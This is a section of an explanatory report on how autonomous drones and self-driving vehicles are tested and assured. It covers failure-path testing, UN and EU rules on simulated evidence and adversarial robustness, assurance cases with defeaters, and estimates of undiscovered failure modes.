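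Failure-path testing follows a sequence of events that could lead to an error and checks whether the system handles it safely. Typical triggers are invalid inputs, slow networks, crashes and two processes competing for the same data. For the drone, one path starts when the alarm rejects the satellite signal and low sun then blinds the camera. The tester checks whether the drone climbs away from the line or continues on its last known position, and whether it records what happened. The guidebook recommends automating such tests and repeating them after every software change. It warns that mapping every path can be hard, especially in a complex system, and that the tests can raise false alarms or miss failures.

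### What authorities accept as simulated evidence

Regulators of self-driving vehicles accept simulation only alongside other tests. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules for these vehicles. According to UN News (2026), a self-driving vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must validate their virtual test environments and monitor vehicles in service.

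UN Regulation No. 185, the version of the rules for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, can't enter into force before late January 2027. According to a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

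The rules give manufacturers a lot of freedom in how they prove safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A June proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain.

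These UN rules concern foreseeable conditions more than hostile ones. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divides driving into nominal, critical and failure situations, with no separate category for attacks. A regulator could reasonably call jamming foreseeable in a region where it happens every week, but could less easily say the same of a pattern optimised against one particular vision network.

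The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, is in force. Manufacturers must show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios" (EUR-Lex version). Under the 2022 text, they may use simulation if they can show that it is credible. They must explain what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the assessment. For simulated attacks, accuracy would usually be the hardest of these to show, because few manufacturers have measurements from real attacks to compare with.

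The EU and UN rules deal with attackers mainly through cyber security. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to assess threats, including spoofed satellite-navigation messages, and to test their security measures before approval. However, a sticker on a road sign does not breach any computer system, so a manufacturer could leave it out of both the cyber security tests and the ordinary driving scenarios. The same gap could affect reporting after a car goes on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists a proposal to report any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant control unit, but it is unclear whether an altered sign would count.

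Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses hostile conditions most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance, and it names poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't prescribe simulation or any other test method. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

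Article 15 nevertheless has little direct effect on cars and many drones. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, lawmakers have to take the article's requirements into account when they write vehicle and aviation rules, but manufacturers of these cars and drones don't have to follow the article. The Act also exempts purely military systems. UN Regulation No. 185 covers only road vehicles, so the drone team can use it as a model but can't get its drone approved under it.

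### From the catalogue to an assurance case

A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which Kapusta and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. Analysts split the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The Department of Defense also recommends listing and answering "defeaters", which are facts that would make a claim false.

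Suppose the drone team has finished its next cycle and wants to claim that the drone stays at least 5 m from the line when one person with one transmitter spoofs it for up to 60 seconds.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested ranges cover what this opponent can do | Threat list and transmitter measurements | A new transmitter that can attack for longer |
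| The simulator predicts how the drone responds | Field flights inside and outside the failure band | A real alarm that acts several seconds late |
| The search would have found a remaining failure | It found a planted one in 19 of 20 attempts | A failure much harder to find than the planted one |
| The new alarm creates no greater danger | Replays of logged flights | Logs with no flights in low sun |
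| The drone for approval runs the tested software | Version records | Retraining after the last test |

The main claim depends on all five smaller claims being true. If reviewers are 95% confident in each, their confidence in the main claim is 95% if all the doubts coincide, about 77% (0.95⁵) if the doubts are independent, and 75% in the worst case. Such percentages are mostly judgement, and the Department of Defense warns that overall confidence is hard to calculate. The arithmetic still shows why adding evidence for the strongest claim helps little when another claim is weak.

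Linking catalogue entries to claims saves work after an update. If engineers change only the alarm, the team has to renew the evidence about spoofing and false alarms but can keep its measurements of the transmitter. Sofia and colleagues hope to automate this, so that a change to one module triggers a review of only the affected arguments. Limiting the review will be harder when a vision network is retrained, since the change can affect every scenario that involves the camera.

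A long list of repaired failures doesn't prove that a system is safe. Forty repairs show that the drone had 40 weaknesses and that testers can no longer trigger them in the same way. The list may be long because the search was thorough or because the drone was badly designed, and it contains no information about weaknesses that nobody has found. Kapusta and colleagues say that no system can be entirely free of risk, and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable within a defined scope.

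New searches of the repaired software are better evidence than the repairs. The team could have two groups search separately and compare their results. Suppose the first group finds 20 failure modes, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second group has found 12 of the first group's 20, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all the failure modes, there are 25 in total. The two groups found 23 between them, so about two would remain undiscovered.

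This estimate assumes that every failure mode is equally easy to find and that the groups work independently. In practice both groups will find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If they share a simulator that doesn't model rain, the estimate won't include failures caused by rain. Two groups with different simulators and search methods would give a more useful estimate.

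The team can also add a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing every failure. A simple program with fixed rules can monitor the system and take over when it approaches a limit, which the Department of Defense calls runtime assurance. For example, the drone could back away whenever the separate distance sensor suggested earlier measures that the line is closer than 8 m. Testers can examine this safeguard much more thoroughly than a neural network, and it would stop many failures that are missing from the catalogue.

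The safeguard needs its own row in the assurance case, with its own defeaters. An opponent might blind the sensor with a laser, or a gust might push the drone from 8 m to 5 m before the motors can respond. If the team can't rule these out, it can narrow the claim, for example by approving flights only in light wind.
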